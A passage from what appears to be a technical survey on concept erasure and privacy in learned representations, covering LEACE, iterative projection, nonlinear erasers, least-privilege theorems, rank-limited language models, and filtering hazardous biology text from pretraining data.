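4. Repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Before erasure, a linear classifier perfectly separated the word vectors of male-leaning and female-leaning words. After 35 rounds of erasure, a linear classifier was right 49.3 percent of the time, but a network with one hidden layer was still right 85.0 percent of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this because they aimed to guard only against linear classifiers.

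The rounds also damage the word vectors. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed only one direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

Researchers have read the number of erasure rounds as a measure of how widely a model spreads a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, wrote that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions in word vectors. But Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the count depends on the particular way the model encodes the information.

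In the simplest case, S and N are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and the property is the sign of S. If the representation is (S, N), one round of erasure removes the first number and leaves N, which is unrelated to the property. If the representation is instead (S + N, N), it contains the same information, since subtracting the second number from the first gives S. A linear probe for the property therefore uses the direction (1, −1). Projecting that direction out leaves a multiple of S + 2N, whose sign still matches the sign of S about 65 percent of the time. Removing the property completely takes a second round, which leaves nothing, although setting the first number to zero would have removed the property and kept N.

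The number of rounds needed to erase a concept can depend on the coordinates used. In a representation of eight numbers with a property that depends on two of them, removing one direction per round took two rounds in well-behaved coordinates. Jin and colleagues stretched the representation in 200 ways that lost no information, and every stretched version took eight rounds. A high number of rounds is therefore not evidence that a concept is spread over many directions, unless the researcher can justify the coordinates.

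### When the probe picks the wrong features

Iterative projection removes whatever features the probe uses, which may include features needed for the main task. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, profession P and gender G, each +1 or −1, which agree for 80 percent of people. A least-squares probe for gender uses only G, so the first round leaves (P, 0). But P alone still predicts gender correctly for 80 percent of people, so the second round removes P too, and the representation can no longer be used to predict profession.

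Kumar and colleagues proved that the first round can already go wrong, even when the gender features alone separate men from women perfectly and a probe gains no accuracy by using anything else. A probe that maximizes its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples, will still put some weight on profession features if they help separate those examples. Projecting along the probe's direction then mixes gender into the profession features, and later rounds cannot undo this. If the probe uses profession features alone, the round damages them and leaves gender untouched.

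A test of concept erasure used clean classifiers, which do not use the concept, so a good eraser should leave their predictions unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words like "nobody". Projection eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever the data used for erasure had any correlation between negation and contradiction. Two tweet classifiers fell below 60 percent accuracy under the same condition.

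Stopping early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task where the concept was sentence length, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, it depended more on length than it had before any erasure. Kumar and colleagues kept the main classifier fixed in these tests. Ravfogel and colleagues retrain its last layer after projecting, which might recover some of the accuracy but could not recover features that the projection has deleted.

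### A proof for linear predictors

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the rounds with a single formula and proved exactly what it achieves. Let X be the representation of a random input, and let Z be its label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. A linear predictor outputs b + AX, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. The loss ℓ can be any *convex* function, meaning that the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the individual losses. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex.

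X *linearly guards* Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. According to the theorem, this is true exactly when

Cov(X, Z) = 0,

that is, when no number in the representation has any covariance with any class label. An equivalent condition is that the average representation is the same in every class.

One half of the proof takes a single line. Because the loss is convex, replacing each representation with the average of its class can only lower the expected loss:

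E[ℓ(b + AX, Z)] ≥ E[ℓ(b + A E[X | Z], Z)] = E[ℓ(b + A E[X], Z)].

The equality holds because all classes have the same average. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives every input the same answer, so no choice of A and b can achieve a lower loss than the best constant predictor.

The other half can be illustrated with cross-entropy loss. The best constant prediction gives each class its overall frequency and has all weights at zero. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class i is −Cov(X, Zᵢ). If that covariance is nonzero, a small change in the weights lowers the loss, so a linear predictor does better than the constant one.

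The theorem explains why a single projection could match 35 rounds. Guarding a property against linear predictors only requires making the class averages equal, and with two classes, one projection does this by removing the difference between the averages.

### Changing the data as little as possible

A developer could make the class averages equal by replacing every representation with zeros, which would guard everything and be useless. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the linear change that achieves Cov(X, Z) = 0 while moving the representations the least on average. The answer is

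r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ), where

- μ is the average representation;
- W is a *whitening* matrix, the pseudoinverse of Σ^½, where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. It rescales the data so that every direction in which they vary has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated;
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened data covary with the labels, which are the columns of W Cov(X, Z);
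- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W and undoes the whitening.

The formula centres and whitens a representation, picks out the part that covaries with the labels, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, for a property with two values this removes at most one direction. If s is the covariance between X and such a property, and Σ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

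r(x) = x − s · (sᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / (sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s).

In the example with profession and gender, P and G have averages of zero and a covariance of 0.6, and s = (0.6, 1). The eraser turns (P, G) into (P − 0.6G, 0). The first number is now ±0.4 for people whose profession and gender agree and ±1.6 for the rest, and its average is zero for both men and women. Its sign still gives every person's profession, whereas iterative projection destroyed that information.

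Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which move each point to the nearest place on a line or plane. But the theorem only determines which direction must be removed, so the developer can choose where the points land. In the example, an orthogonal projection that removes the direction (0.6, 1) moves the points by a mean squared distance of 1.53. LEACE moves them by 1.36, because it accounts for the correlation between the two numbers. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear eraser with a constant term moves the points less, and that this holds for a whole family of distance measures.

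The difference in the number of dimensions removed is much larger in real models. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to hide 18 parts of speech in BERT. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, and a linear probe could still predict the part of speech better than guessing.

Belrose and colleagues also removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap rose again to 0.158. Linear guarding therefore did not ensure equal treatment within each profession.

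The guarantee applies only to the data used to calculate the averages and covariances. A new sample of people will have slightly different averages, so a little linear information can remain. Jin and colleagues warn that if an auditor fits the eraser and trains a linear probe on the same sample, the probe must fail algebraically, so its failure doesn't show whether the erasure works on new data. The auditor needs three separate sets of people for fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing the probe.

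### Four points that the eraser leaves alone

The two fair coin tosses from the discussion of usable information also show what linear guarding leaves out. Each toss is recorded as 1 or −1, and the property Z is the sign of their product.

| Representation (x₁, x₂) | Z |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + |
| (−1, −1) | + |
| (1, −1) | − |
| (−1, 1) | − |

The two positive points average to (0, 0), and so do the two negative points. The covariance with Z is therefore zero, so these representations already guard Z linearly and LEACE leaves them unchanged. No linear predictor can have an average cross-entropy below 0.693, the loss from giving both answers a probability of one half. But multiplying a point's two coordinates recovers Z without error.

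The example also shows how information can leak within subgroups. Let x₁ be +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and let Z be gender. A linear predictor gets no information about gender across the whole group, but x₂ predicts gender perfectly among nurses alone. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed the same risk in iterative projection, so when they worked with biographies, they trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

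A linear rule can still reach 75 percent accuracy on the four points, where guessing gets 50. The rule "answer + if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" is wrong only about (−1, −1). This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses. The number of mistakes is not a convex loss, because it counts a confident mistake and a narrow one alike. If the rule is turned into a predictor with log-odds of x₁ + x₂ − 1, its loss is about 0.31 on each of the three points it gets right and 3.05 on the fourth. The average is 1.00, higher than the constant predictor's 0.693. Ordinary training minimizes the loss, so it produces the constant predictor instead of this rule. An attacker can find the rule by setting the threshold by hand or by searching for the most accurate one.

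The same thing happens with profession and gender. After erasure, the sign of P − 0.6G still matches gender for 80 percent of people because it gives their profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly notes that equal averages do not force AUC down to 0.5. In this example, AUC is 0.64. An evaluator who reports that a linear probe trained with cross-entropy has failed should therefore also search directly for accurate thresholds.

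### How a later classifier can reopen the leak

Developers often erase a property from a model's last layer and then train a linear classifier on top for some other task. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that this classifier can still reveal the property, even though it is linear, if it chooses among more than two classes.

Their example resembles the four points, with a cluster of data in each quarter of the plane. A classifier with four classes computes a score for each class that is linear in the representation, then picks the class with the highest score, which is a nonlinear step. If the weights for the classes are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the point (1, 1) gets scores of 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier picks the first class. It identifies the correct quarter for every other point in the same way. The first and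 third classes correspond to + and the other two to −, so anyone who sees the classifier's answer can tell whether a point is + or −.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell proved that if a later classifier has only two classes, its answers cannot carry more information about a two-valued property than the representations do. Their proof relies on a stricter definition of guarding than LEACE's, one that limits predictors to a fixed degree of confidence. The four points do not meet this stricter definition. The threshold rule that gets three of them right has only two possible answers, and those answers carry 0.31 bits of information about Z, out of a possible 1.

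The researchers also tested real BERT representations of biographies. After linear erasure, a linear probe for gender was at most two points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. But the researchers could still train classifiers with four to eight classes whose outputs revealed gender almost perfectly. They trained these classifiers to expose gender, so the classes did not correspond to professions. Ordinary classifiers that distinguished two professions revealed much less about gender. The experiment shows that a malicious developer could build a classifier that leaks an erased concept, but it is weaker evidence that such leaks happen by accident.

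### Erasing against nonlinear probes

One response is to extend the theorem to more powerful predictors, such as the polynomials considered in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025). A quadratic predictor can multiply two numbers in the representation, and it cannot do better than a constant prediction if the classes have equal averages and equal covariances. The four points fail this condition because the average of x₁x₂ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other.

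Making the classes' covariances equal is harder than making their averages equal. The exact method, QLEACE, applies a different transformation to each class, so it works only on inputs whose class is already known. The transformations can also leave traces of their own. Quirke and Belrose used QLEACE to erase the classes from a collection of small photographs, then trained networks to classify them. This was harder for simple networks than classifying the original photographs. Two modern designs did poorly for about 16 passes through the data, but then their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on the originals, evidently because they had learned to recognise the transformations. A variant that applies the same transformation to every class avoids this problem, but it removes only part of the quadratic information.

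*Kernel methods* instead calculate many nonlinear features from the representation and erase the property linearly from those features. For the four points, suppose the features are x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. Linear erasure deletes x₁x₂ but leaves x₁ and x₂, which an attacker can multiply to recover the third. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, identify this as the general weakness of kernel erasers, which guard only against predictors that are linear in the chosen features. Belrose and colleagues also note that erasers built with one set of features work poorly against predictors that use a different set.

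Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues propose, tries to make the representation statistically independent of the property, in which case no predictor of any kind could succeed. It measures dependence by searching for a function of the representation and a function of the property whose values are correlated. For the four points, the product x₁x₂ is such a function. The measure adds up the strength of all such relationships, and for suitable families of functions it is zero only if the two are independent. From n examples, the estimate is

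(1/n²) trace(K H L H),

where K records how similar each pair of representations is, L records how similar their labels are, and H subtracts averages. The result is high when examples with similar representations tend to share the property.

Obliviator trains a small network to reduce this number while keeping the representation dependent on its original content and, if labels are available, on the main task. It then rearranges the result to make the useful information more prominent, and repeats both steps. Akbari and colleagues measured leakage as the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes. On three tasks with tweets and biographies, probes still scored 12 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier method when BERT had been fine-tuned on the task, and 8 to 12 points above when it had not. After Obliviator, they scored close to chance.

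With task labels, Obliviator removed race from representations of tweets with little loss of accuracy on mood or on whether the tweet mentioned someone. The loss was more noticeable without task labels. It also grew when the sample used for erasure exaggerated the correlation between race and mood. Removing gender from biographies generally reduced accuracy more, though accuracy on professions fell only mildly with task labels and a larger language model, DeepSeek. Akbari and colleagues conclude that some of the loss reflects how a particular model mixes information about gender and profession, rather than a real link between the two.

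*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, July 2026) contains the broadest comparison. Its method builds on an idea from *Shielded Representations* (2023), which trains a neural probe and uses its gradients to push every representation to a point where the probe's output is uncertain. For each representation, MANCE also finds the most similar unaltered ones and computes the main directions in which they differ from each other. It moves the representation only in those directions and only a short way, so that the result still resembles something the model could have produced. It repeats this process, training a new probe every eight rounds.

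Of the 119 test settings, 39 use text and combine 13 language models with three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety). The other 80 use photographs of faces and combine 40 attributes to erase with two sets of other attributes to preserve. After erasure, Avitan and colleagues trained a new probe with 128 hidden units and recorded how many percentage points more accurate it was than always guessing the most common label. They counted only results in which the accuracy of a probe for a second concept, such as profession, fell by no more than a set limit. The table gives average leakage on text. "At chance" means leakage within half a point of zero, and is given out of the settings where the method stayed within the limit.

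| Method | Leakage, loss up to 1 point | At chance | Leakage, loss up to 5 points | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| *Shielded Representations* | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE alone | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 1.8 | 24 of 39 |
| LEACE, then MANCE | 1.4 | 23 of 38 | 0.7 | 29 of 39 |
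| LEACE, covariance step, then MANCE | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

A small network can still detect a great deal after the linear methods are applied, although those methods were enough to remove sycophancy. The full version of MANCE removes almost everything this probe can detect if the developer accepts some damage. Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to remove because it correlates with profession. With a loss of up to five points allowed, the full version reduced the probe to chance on gender in 12 of the 13 language models, while Obliviator did so in none. On faces, the full version stayed within a one-point loss for only 19 of 40 attributes when the attributes to preserve were those most correlated with the target. For example, wearing lipstick has a correlation of about 0.8 with being recorded as male or female.

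These results are probably somewhat optimistic. For each method that works in steps, Avitan and colleagues reported the step with the least leakage on the test data, which favours methods with many steps to choose from. Their two summaries are also inconsistent about Obliviator, which is within the one-point limit in all 39 text settings in one summary and in only 13 in the other. Above all, they used only one size of probe, a modest one, and MANCE had itself trained against neural probes. Avitan and colleagues say that their figures are measurements under one type of probe and do not guarantee that nobody can recover the concept.

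Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can efficiently erase a property against all nonlinear predictors without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the property in encrypted form, and a method that cannot find it cannot remove it without also removing other information.

### The layers that erasure does not touch

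All these methods alter representations at one place in a model. Suppose a developer erases dialect from the last hidden layer of a classifier that predicts the sentiment of tweets. The tweet and the earlier layers still contain information about dialect. Someone with the model's weights can delete the eraser, or attach a new output to the layer below it. Song and Shmatikov's censored face classifiers had the same weakness, since the uncensored layers still helped to identify people.

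If information is erased at an early layer, the later layers can turn what was hidden from linear predictors back into a form that a linear predictor can use, because those layers are nonlinear, as in the coin-toss example. In a language model, if the eraser alters the representation of only one word, later layers can also copy the information back from the representations of other words.

Belrose and colleagues therefore tried erasing a concept at every layer, which they call *concept scrubbing*. They fit LEACE to the first layer, pass the altered representations to the second, fit it again there, and continue to the last layer. The order matters because each erasure changes what the later layers compute, so an eraser fitted to the untouched model might miss some of the concept.

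Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech from seven language models, then measured how many bits the models needed to predict each byte of text, where fewer is better. For the smallest LLaMA model, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the harm came from losing information tied to parts of speech. An older eraser that does not adjust for correlations raised it to 3.24. For the largest Pythia model, LEACE raised the figure from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 for a predictor based only on how common each word is. Parts of speech are central to predicting text, so erasing a narrower concept might do much less harm, but Belrose and colleagues did not test one.

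Scrubbing prevents only linear predictors from recovering the concept at each layer, and Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under this constraint would learn to store the concept in a nonlinear form. Scrubbing also leaves the input unchanged, so anyone who has the tweets can train a dialect detector on them directly, as Elazar and Goldberg did. Erasure can therefore protect a person's privacy only from someone who has the altered representations but not the text, the earlier layers or another copy of the data.

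## Can a representation serve one task and reveal nothing else?

Concept erasure starts from a list of properties to hide, but nobody can list every inference a company might draw from a person's data. Some researchers have therefore proposed a stricter goal, a representation that contains what the task needs and nothing else. Stadler and colleagues defined this goal precisely and proved that if labels are uncertain, no useful representation can fully achieve it.

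### What the answer alone gives away

Suppose half of the people in a photo collection are women, and 70 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men are smiling. A company receives only the label "smiling" for one of them. Smiling women make up 35 percent of the collection and smiling men 20 percent, so the chance that this person is a woman rises from 50 percent to 35/55, or about 64 percent. For someone who isn't smiling, the better guess is a man, because unsmiling men make up 30 percent of the collection and unsmiling women 15 percent. Guessing this way is right for 35 + 30 = 65 percent of people, compared with 50 percent without the label.

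Stadler and colleagues call this the task's *fundamental leakage*, because anyone who learns the correct label can make the same guess. In LFWA+, a collection of 13,143 face photographs, the label "attractive" correlates with "male" at −0.31, which slightly improves guesses about gender. Users who ask for an attractiveness score may not expect to reveal their gender. Providers can't list every attribute that correlates with a task, so Stadler and colleagues suggest measuring this leakage for the most sensitive ones and informing users.

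### Measuring what leaks beyond the answer

The principle of least privilege comes from computer security, where it means that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. Stadler and colleagues count the ability to infer an attribute as a privilege. Let X be a photo, Y its correct label, Z the representation that the user shares, and S any other attribute. Assuming that everyone guesses as well as possible, they define

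- utility = log₂ (accuracy at guessing Y from Z ÷ accuracy of always guessing the most common Y), and
- leakage of S = log₂ (accuracy at guessing S from Z and Y ÷ accuracy at guessing S from Y alone).

One bit of either means Z doubles the accuracy. If a representation trained to predict smiling revealed gender perfectly, the leakage would be log₂(1/0.65) = 0.62 bits. A representation satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if the leakage is at most γ for *every* attribute, including those nobody has thought of. With γ = 0, the representation reveals nothing beyond the correct label.

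### Why a useful representation must leak

The theorem assumes that every photo has some chance of receiving each label, as when people disagree about who is smiling. Under this assumption, no representation with utility above γ satisfies the principle with parameter γ. For some attribute, then, the leakage is at least as large as the utility. The proof has three steps:

1. **Find the largest leakage when the attacker doesn't know the label.** Over all possible attributes, it is log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z|x), where P(z|x) is the probability that photo x produces representation z.
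2. **Give the attacker the label.** This could help the attacker rule out photos that never receive that label, and the maximum would then cover only the remaining photos. But every photo can receive every label, so the attacker can rule out none of them and the largest leakage stays the same.
3. **Compare it with the utility.** The model computes Z from the photo alone, so Z can be informative about the label only by being informative about the photo. The utility therefore cannot exceed the largest leakage.

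A collection of two equally common photos, A and B, illustrates what the leaking attribute can be. People label A as smiling 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent of the time. The representation reveals which photo it came from. This raises the accuracy of guessing the label from 50 to 90 percent, so the representation's utility is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits. The label alone already identifies the photo 90 percent of the time, so the photo's identity leaks only log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits.

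The theorem requires some attribute to leak at least 0.85 bits, and an artificial code number assigned to each record does. If the label fits the photo, as it does for 90 percent of records, the code is a random whole number from 1 to 9. Otherwise it is 10. To someone who knows only the label, all ten codes are equally likely, so a guess is correct 10 percent of the time. Someone who also has the representation knows whether the label fits, and guesses correctly with probability 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. This doubles their accuracy, so the code leaks 1 bit.

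### How little the theorem requires

No auditor would care about that code number. The theorem proves that some attribute leaks, but that attribute may be harmless or meaningless, so the theorem is not evidence that a particular classifier reveals race.

The leakage measure is also a ratio, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent in the chance of guessing a code counts as much as a rise from 50 to 100 percent. If people labelled the two photos consistently 99.9 percent of the time, a similar code with 1,000 values would cause only the smaller rise but would still leak 1 bit.

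The theorem also doesn't require a large leak. In the two-photo example, the representation amounts to a one-word answer, "smiling" or "not smiling". Even this answer violates the principle for any γ below 1, because the definition compares the answer with the correct label, which the model can only estimate. But an answer with two possible values can't leak more than 1 bit about anything. The probe that identified people from Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier did far better than the classifier's one-word answer would allow, so most of that leak came from sharing a whole layer of the network. Users who can run the model on their own device could avoid that part of the leak by sending only the answer.

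The theorem doesn't apply when the input determines the label with certainty, as when the input is a number and the label is whether it is even. In that case, sending only the label satisfies the principle with γ = 0.

Stadler and colleagues also compare least privilege with *local differential privacy*, which adds randomness so that no input is more than 2^ε times as likely as another to produce a given output. They prove that this satisfies least privilege with γ = ε, and conclude that least privilege cannot preserve more accuracy. The proof does not establish this, because least privilege is a weaker protection. In the two-photo example, the plain answer satisfies least privilege with γ = 1 and predicts the label with 90 percent accuracy. Local differential privacy with ε = 1 would require giving the wrong answer a third of the time, which lowers the accuracy to 63 percent.

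### Tests with real attributes

The theorem could hold only for artificial attributes, so experiments have to show whether meaningful ones leak too. Stadler and colleagues chose 12 attributes from LFWA+ and trained a small image network on each. They then used a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) to try to predict the other attributes from the network's last layer and the task label.

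For every task, the leakage of at least one other attribute exceeded the network's utility. Representations trained on smiling revealed whether a person was white, and those trained on oval faces revealed gender. When the researchers used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that leaked most, it leaked less but another attribute leaked more, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. Results were similar for earlier layers, a larger network and 5.2 million hospital records. When representations were trained with another adversarial method to predict income from census data, the leakage of two of the four sensitive attributes exceeded the utility.

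These results show that leakage isn't confined to contrived codes. But leakage can exceed utility just because the utility is small. If 80 percent of faces share a label, even a perfect classifier has a utility of only log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits. For a privacy decision, the amount leaked about each sensitive attribute is more informative than whether it exceeds the utility.

### Hiding one named attribute

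Hiding a single attribute is much easier, and sometimes it doesn't reduce performance on the task. For example, if women and men smiled equally often, the correct label for whether someone is smiling would reveal nothing about gender, and a representation consisting only of that label would serve the task perfectly.

If 70 percent of women and 40 percent of men are smiling, hiding gender must make a smile classifier less accurate. When the representation reveals nothing about gender, any classifier that uses it must label the same share of women and men as smiling. If that share is q percent, the classifier is wrong about at least |70 − q| percent of the women and |40 − q| percent of the men, and these error rates add up to at least 30 points. With equally large groups, accuracy cannot exceed 85 percent. If the classifier may label women as smiling up to d points more often than men, the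 minimum sum of the error rates falls to 30 − d points.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, proved a general bound of this kind:

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ ½ (D − √a)².

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much the label's distribution differs between the groups. The attacker's advantage, a, is the largest difference between the groups in how often any classifier using the representation outputs "yes". The bound applies when a is at most D². For smiling, D is 0.26, so hiding gender completely (a = 0) requires error rates that add up to at least 3.3 points. The actual minimum is 30 points, so a low bound doesn't mean that an attribute can be hidden with little loss of accuracy. The researchers also compared nine methods on census records and faces. None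 achieved both perfect hiding and full accuracy, and adversarial training generally gave the best compromise.

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) plots each representation by how much information it carries about the label and about the attribute. The ideal representation carries full information about the label and none about the attribute, but this may be impossible if the two are related. In the smiling example, a representation that determines the label must reveal at least 0.067 bits about gender, out of a possible 1. A developer can achieve any compromise between two representations by choosing randomly between them for each input.

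### What can survive perfect erasure

A developer who shares representations for many purposes may not know the task in advance. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much information about the original representation X can remain in an erased version Z that reveals nothing about a concept A. They start from the identity

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) − I(Z; A | X).

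Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is zero because the eraser computes Z from X alone. The middle term cannot exceed H(X | A), the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known. Therefore

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

If a developer wants to keep more than this, every extra bit comes with at least one bit of leakage about the concept.

Suppose a representation X has four equally likely values, two for women and two for men. X then carries 2 bits, 1 of which is gender, so an eraser that removes all information about gender can keep at most 1 bit. It can keep that full bit by mapping the first value in each pair to z₁ and the second to z₂. Someone who sees only z₁ learns nothing about gender, but someone who also knows the gender can recover the original value exactly.

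Chowdhury and colleagues argue that an eraser can reach this limit only if every group has the same list of probabilities, possibly in a different order. They also assume finitely many representations, with none shared between groups. If the probabilities don't match, perfect erasure is still possible, but it loses more information.

A representation can reach the limit and still be useless for a particular task. Suppose half of the people are women, 80 percent of the women are nurses and 20 percent are surgeons, and the men have the opposite split. Because both groups split 80 to 20, an eraser can keep the maximum of 0.72 bits. To do so, it must give female nurses and male surgeons the same representation, since each makes up 80 percent of their group. That representation shows whether someone has the usual profession for their gender, but it predicts profession no better than chance. An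 eraser designed for predicting profession could hide gender just as completely and still allow 70 percent accuracy.

In tests on artificial data, Chowdhury and colleagues' erasers reached the limit when the groups' probabilities matched. When they didn't match, the erasers still hid the concept perfectly but preserved less information. LEACE and iterative projection kept a lot of information but leaked the concept. The researchers also removed gender from word vectors and religion from an OpenAI model's representations of online comments. Their method leaked less than the alternatives and kept about as much information as earlier nonlinear methods. For these word vectors and comments, they had to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the mathematical guarantee no longer strictly applied.

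Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reach the same limit in a different way in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train one network to produce the erased representation and another to rebuild the original from it and the concept label. If the rebuilding is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the concept, it contains exactly H(X | A) bits about the original. Ordinary training may not fully meet either condition, and the proof also assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept. Still, on short biographies, the method gave a better trade-off between hiding gender and predicting profession than Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator.

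### Limiting what a language model can compute

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies least privilege to abilities instead of personal data. It proposes language models that can use only part of their internal computation for each request. A monitor gathers signals such as the prompt or the user's role, an allocator chooses a privilege level g, and an enforcer applies that level inside the model.

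The enforcer works on the layers that multiply their input by a matrix of weights, W. It replaces W with a product BA, where A turns the input into r numbers and B turns those into the output. At privilege level g, the layer uses only the first g rows of A and the first g columns of B:

W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_g A_g,

where Bᵢ is the i-th column of B and Aᵢ is the i-th row of A. In a model with r = 2,048, setting g to 128 forces everything the layer computes through 128 numbers. This g is the layer's maximum *rank*. Cutting the rank of an ordinary model ruins its predictions, so Rauba and colleagues fine-tune the model at full rank and at a random lower rank in every training step.

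Several allocators were tested on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The model's task was to decide whether one string of letters contains another. The table gives averages over three accuracy targets.

| Allocator | Accuracy (%) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Always full rank | 100 | 2,048 |
| Always lowest rank | 76 | 128 |
| One fixed rank, chosen on separate data | 92 | 597 |
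| Raise the rank step by step while the model is uncertain | 89 | 291 |
| Jump to full rank if the model is uncertain | 90 | 859 |

The step-by-step allocator nearly matches the fixed one while using half the rank. However, it must rerun the model each time it raises the rank, and it would be a poor security rule because it would grant more privilege for dangerous questions that are hard for the model. Rank is also an unreliable measure of ability. Llama-3.2-1B, a model of similar size, was still 96 to 98 percent accurate on each of the study's three string tasks at one sixteenth of its full rank.

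Rauba and colleagues also searched for a combination of layers and ranks in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, that would lower scores on chemistry questions while sparing other subjects. Some combinations suppressed chemistry alone, and others suppressed both chemistry and biology, with little loss in other subjects.

To test whether low rank removes an ability or only hides it, Rauba and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to judge whether brackets are balanced, then told it to refuse and write a poem about the moon. At ranks of 512 and above, the model's accuracy fell to near chance, but a linear probe on the last layer could still identify the correct answer almost as accurately as the model normally did. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe's accuracy also fell to near chance. They conclude that low rank removes the ability.

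For a single run at low rank, this is reasonable evidence, though a nonlinear probe or an earlier layer might still reveal the answer. This test covered only brackets, so it is unclear whether the model that scored poorly on chemistry still represented the answers. The deployed system also keeps all of A and B, and raising g restores the ability without training. The method therefore restricts access to an ability without removing it from the system. This may be enough against a customer who can only send prompts, as long as the allocator cannot be fooled, but someone who has the weights can raise g.

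A developer could release only the low-rank version and delete the unused rows and columns. Users could then no longer restore the full ability by changing one setting, but Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may recover what their method suppresses.

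## Does withholding training data keep an ability from forming?

The methods described so far try to hide or remove something a model would otherwise learn from its training data. A developer can instead leave a subject out of the data, hoping the ability never forms. The best evidence that this works comes from language models trained without certain biology texts. The main evidence against it comes from a genome model trained without certain viruses, but the test itself may explain part of that result.

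### Language models without hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). One learned from ordinary web pages and scientific papers, and the others from versions of the same collection filtered to keep out knowledge that could help someone misuse biology. The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam that covers related but harmless topics as a safe substitute for that knowledge.

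The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. About 92 percent of documents contain too few of them to need a closer look and go straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained on papers that experts had labelled, estimates whether each remaining document covers the unwanted subject. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold.

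In tests, the word list caught 98 percent of the unwanted documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The *strong filter* skips the second stage and removes everything the list flags, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of training. The *weak filter* does the same in the main phase but uses both stages in the final phase, when the models trained on higher-quality text. It therefore keeps more harmless biology. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the filtered models trained on as much text as the others.

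The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 25 on both versions of the biology exam.

| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The researchers used two versions of the exam because simple guessing strategies work too well on the original. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right. For the multiple-choice version, the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. In the other version, the model never saw the options together. The researchers calculated the probability the model gave each answer and counted the most probable one as its choice.

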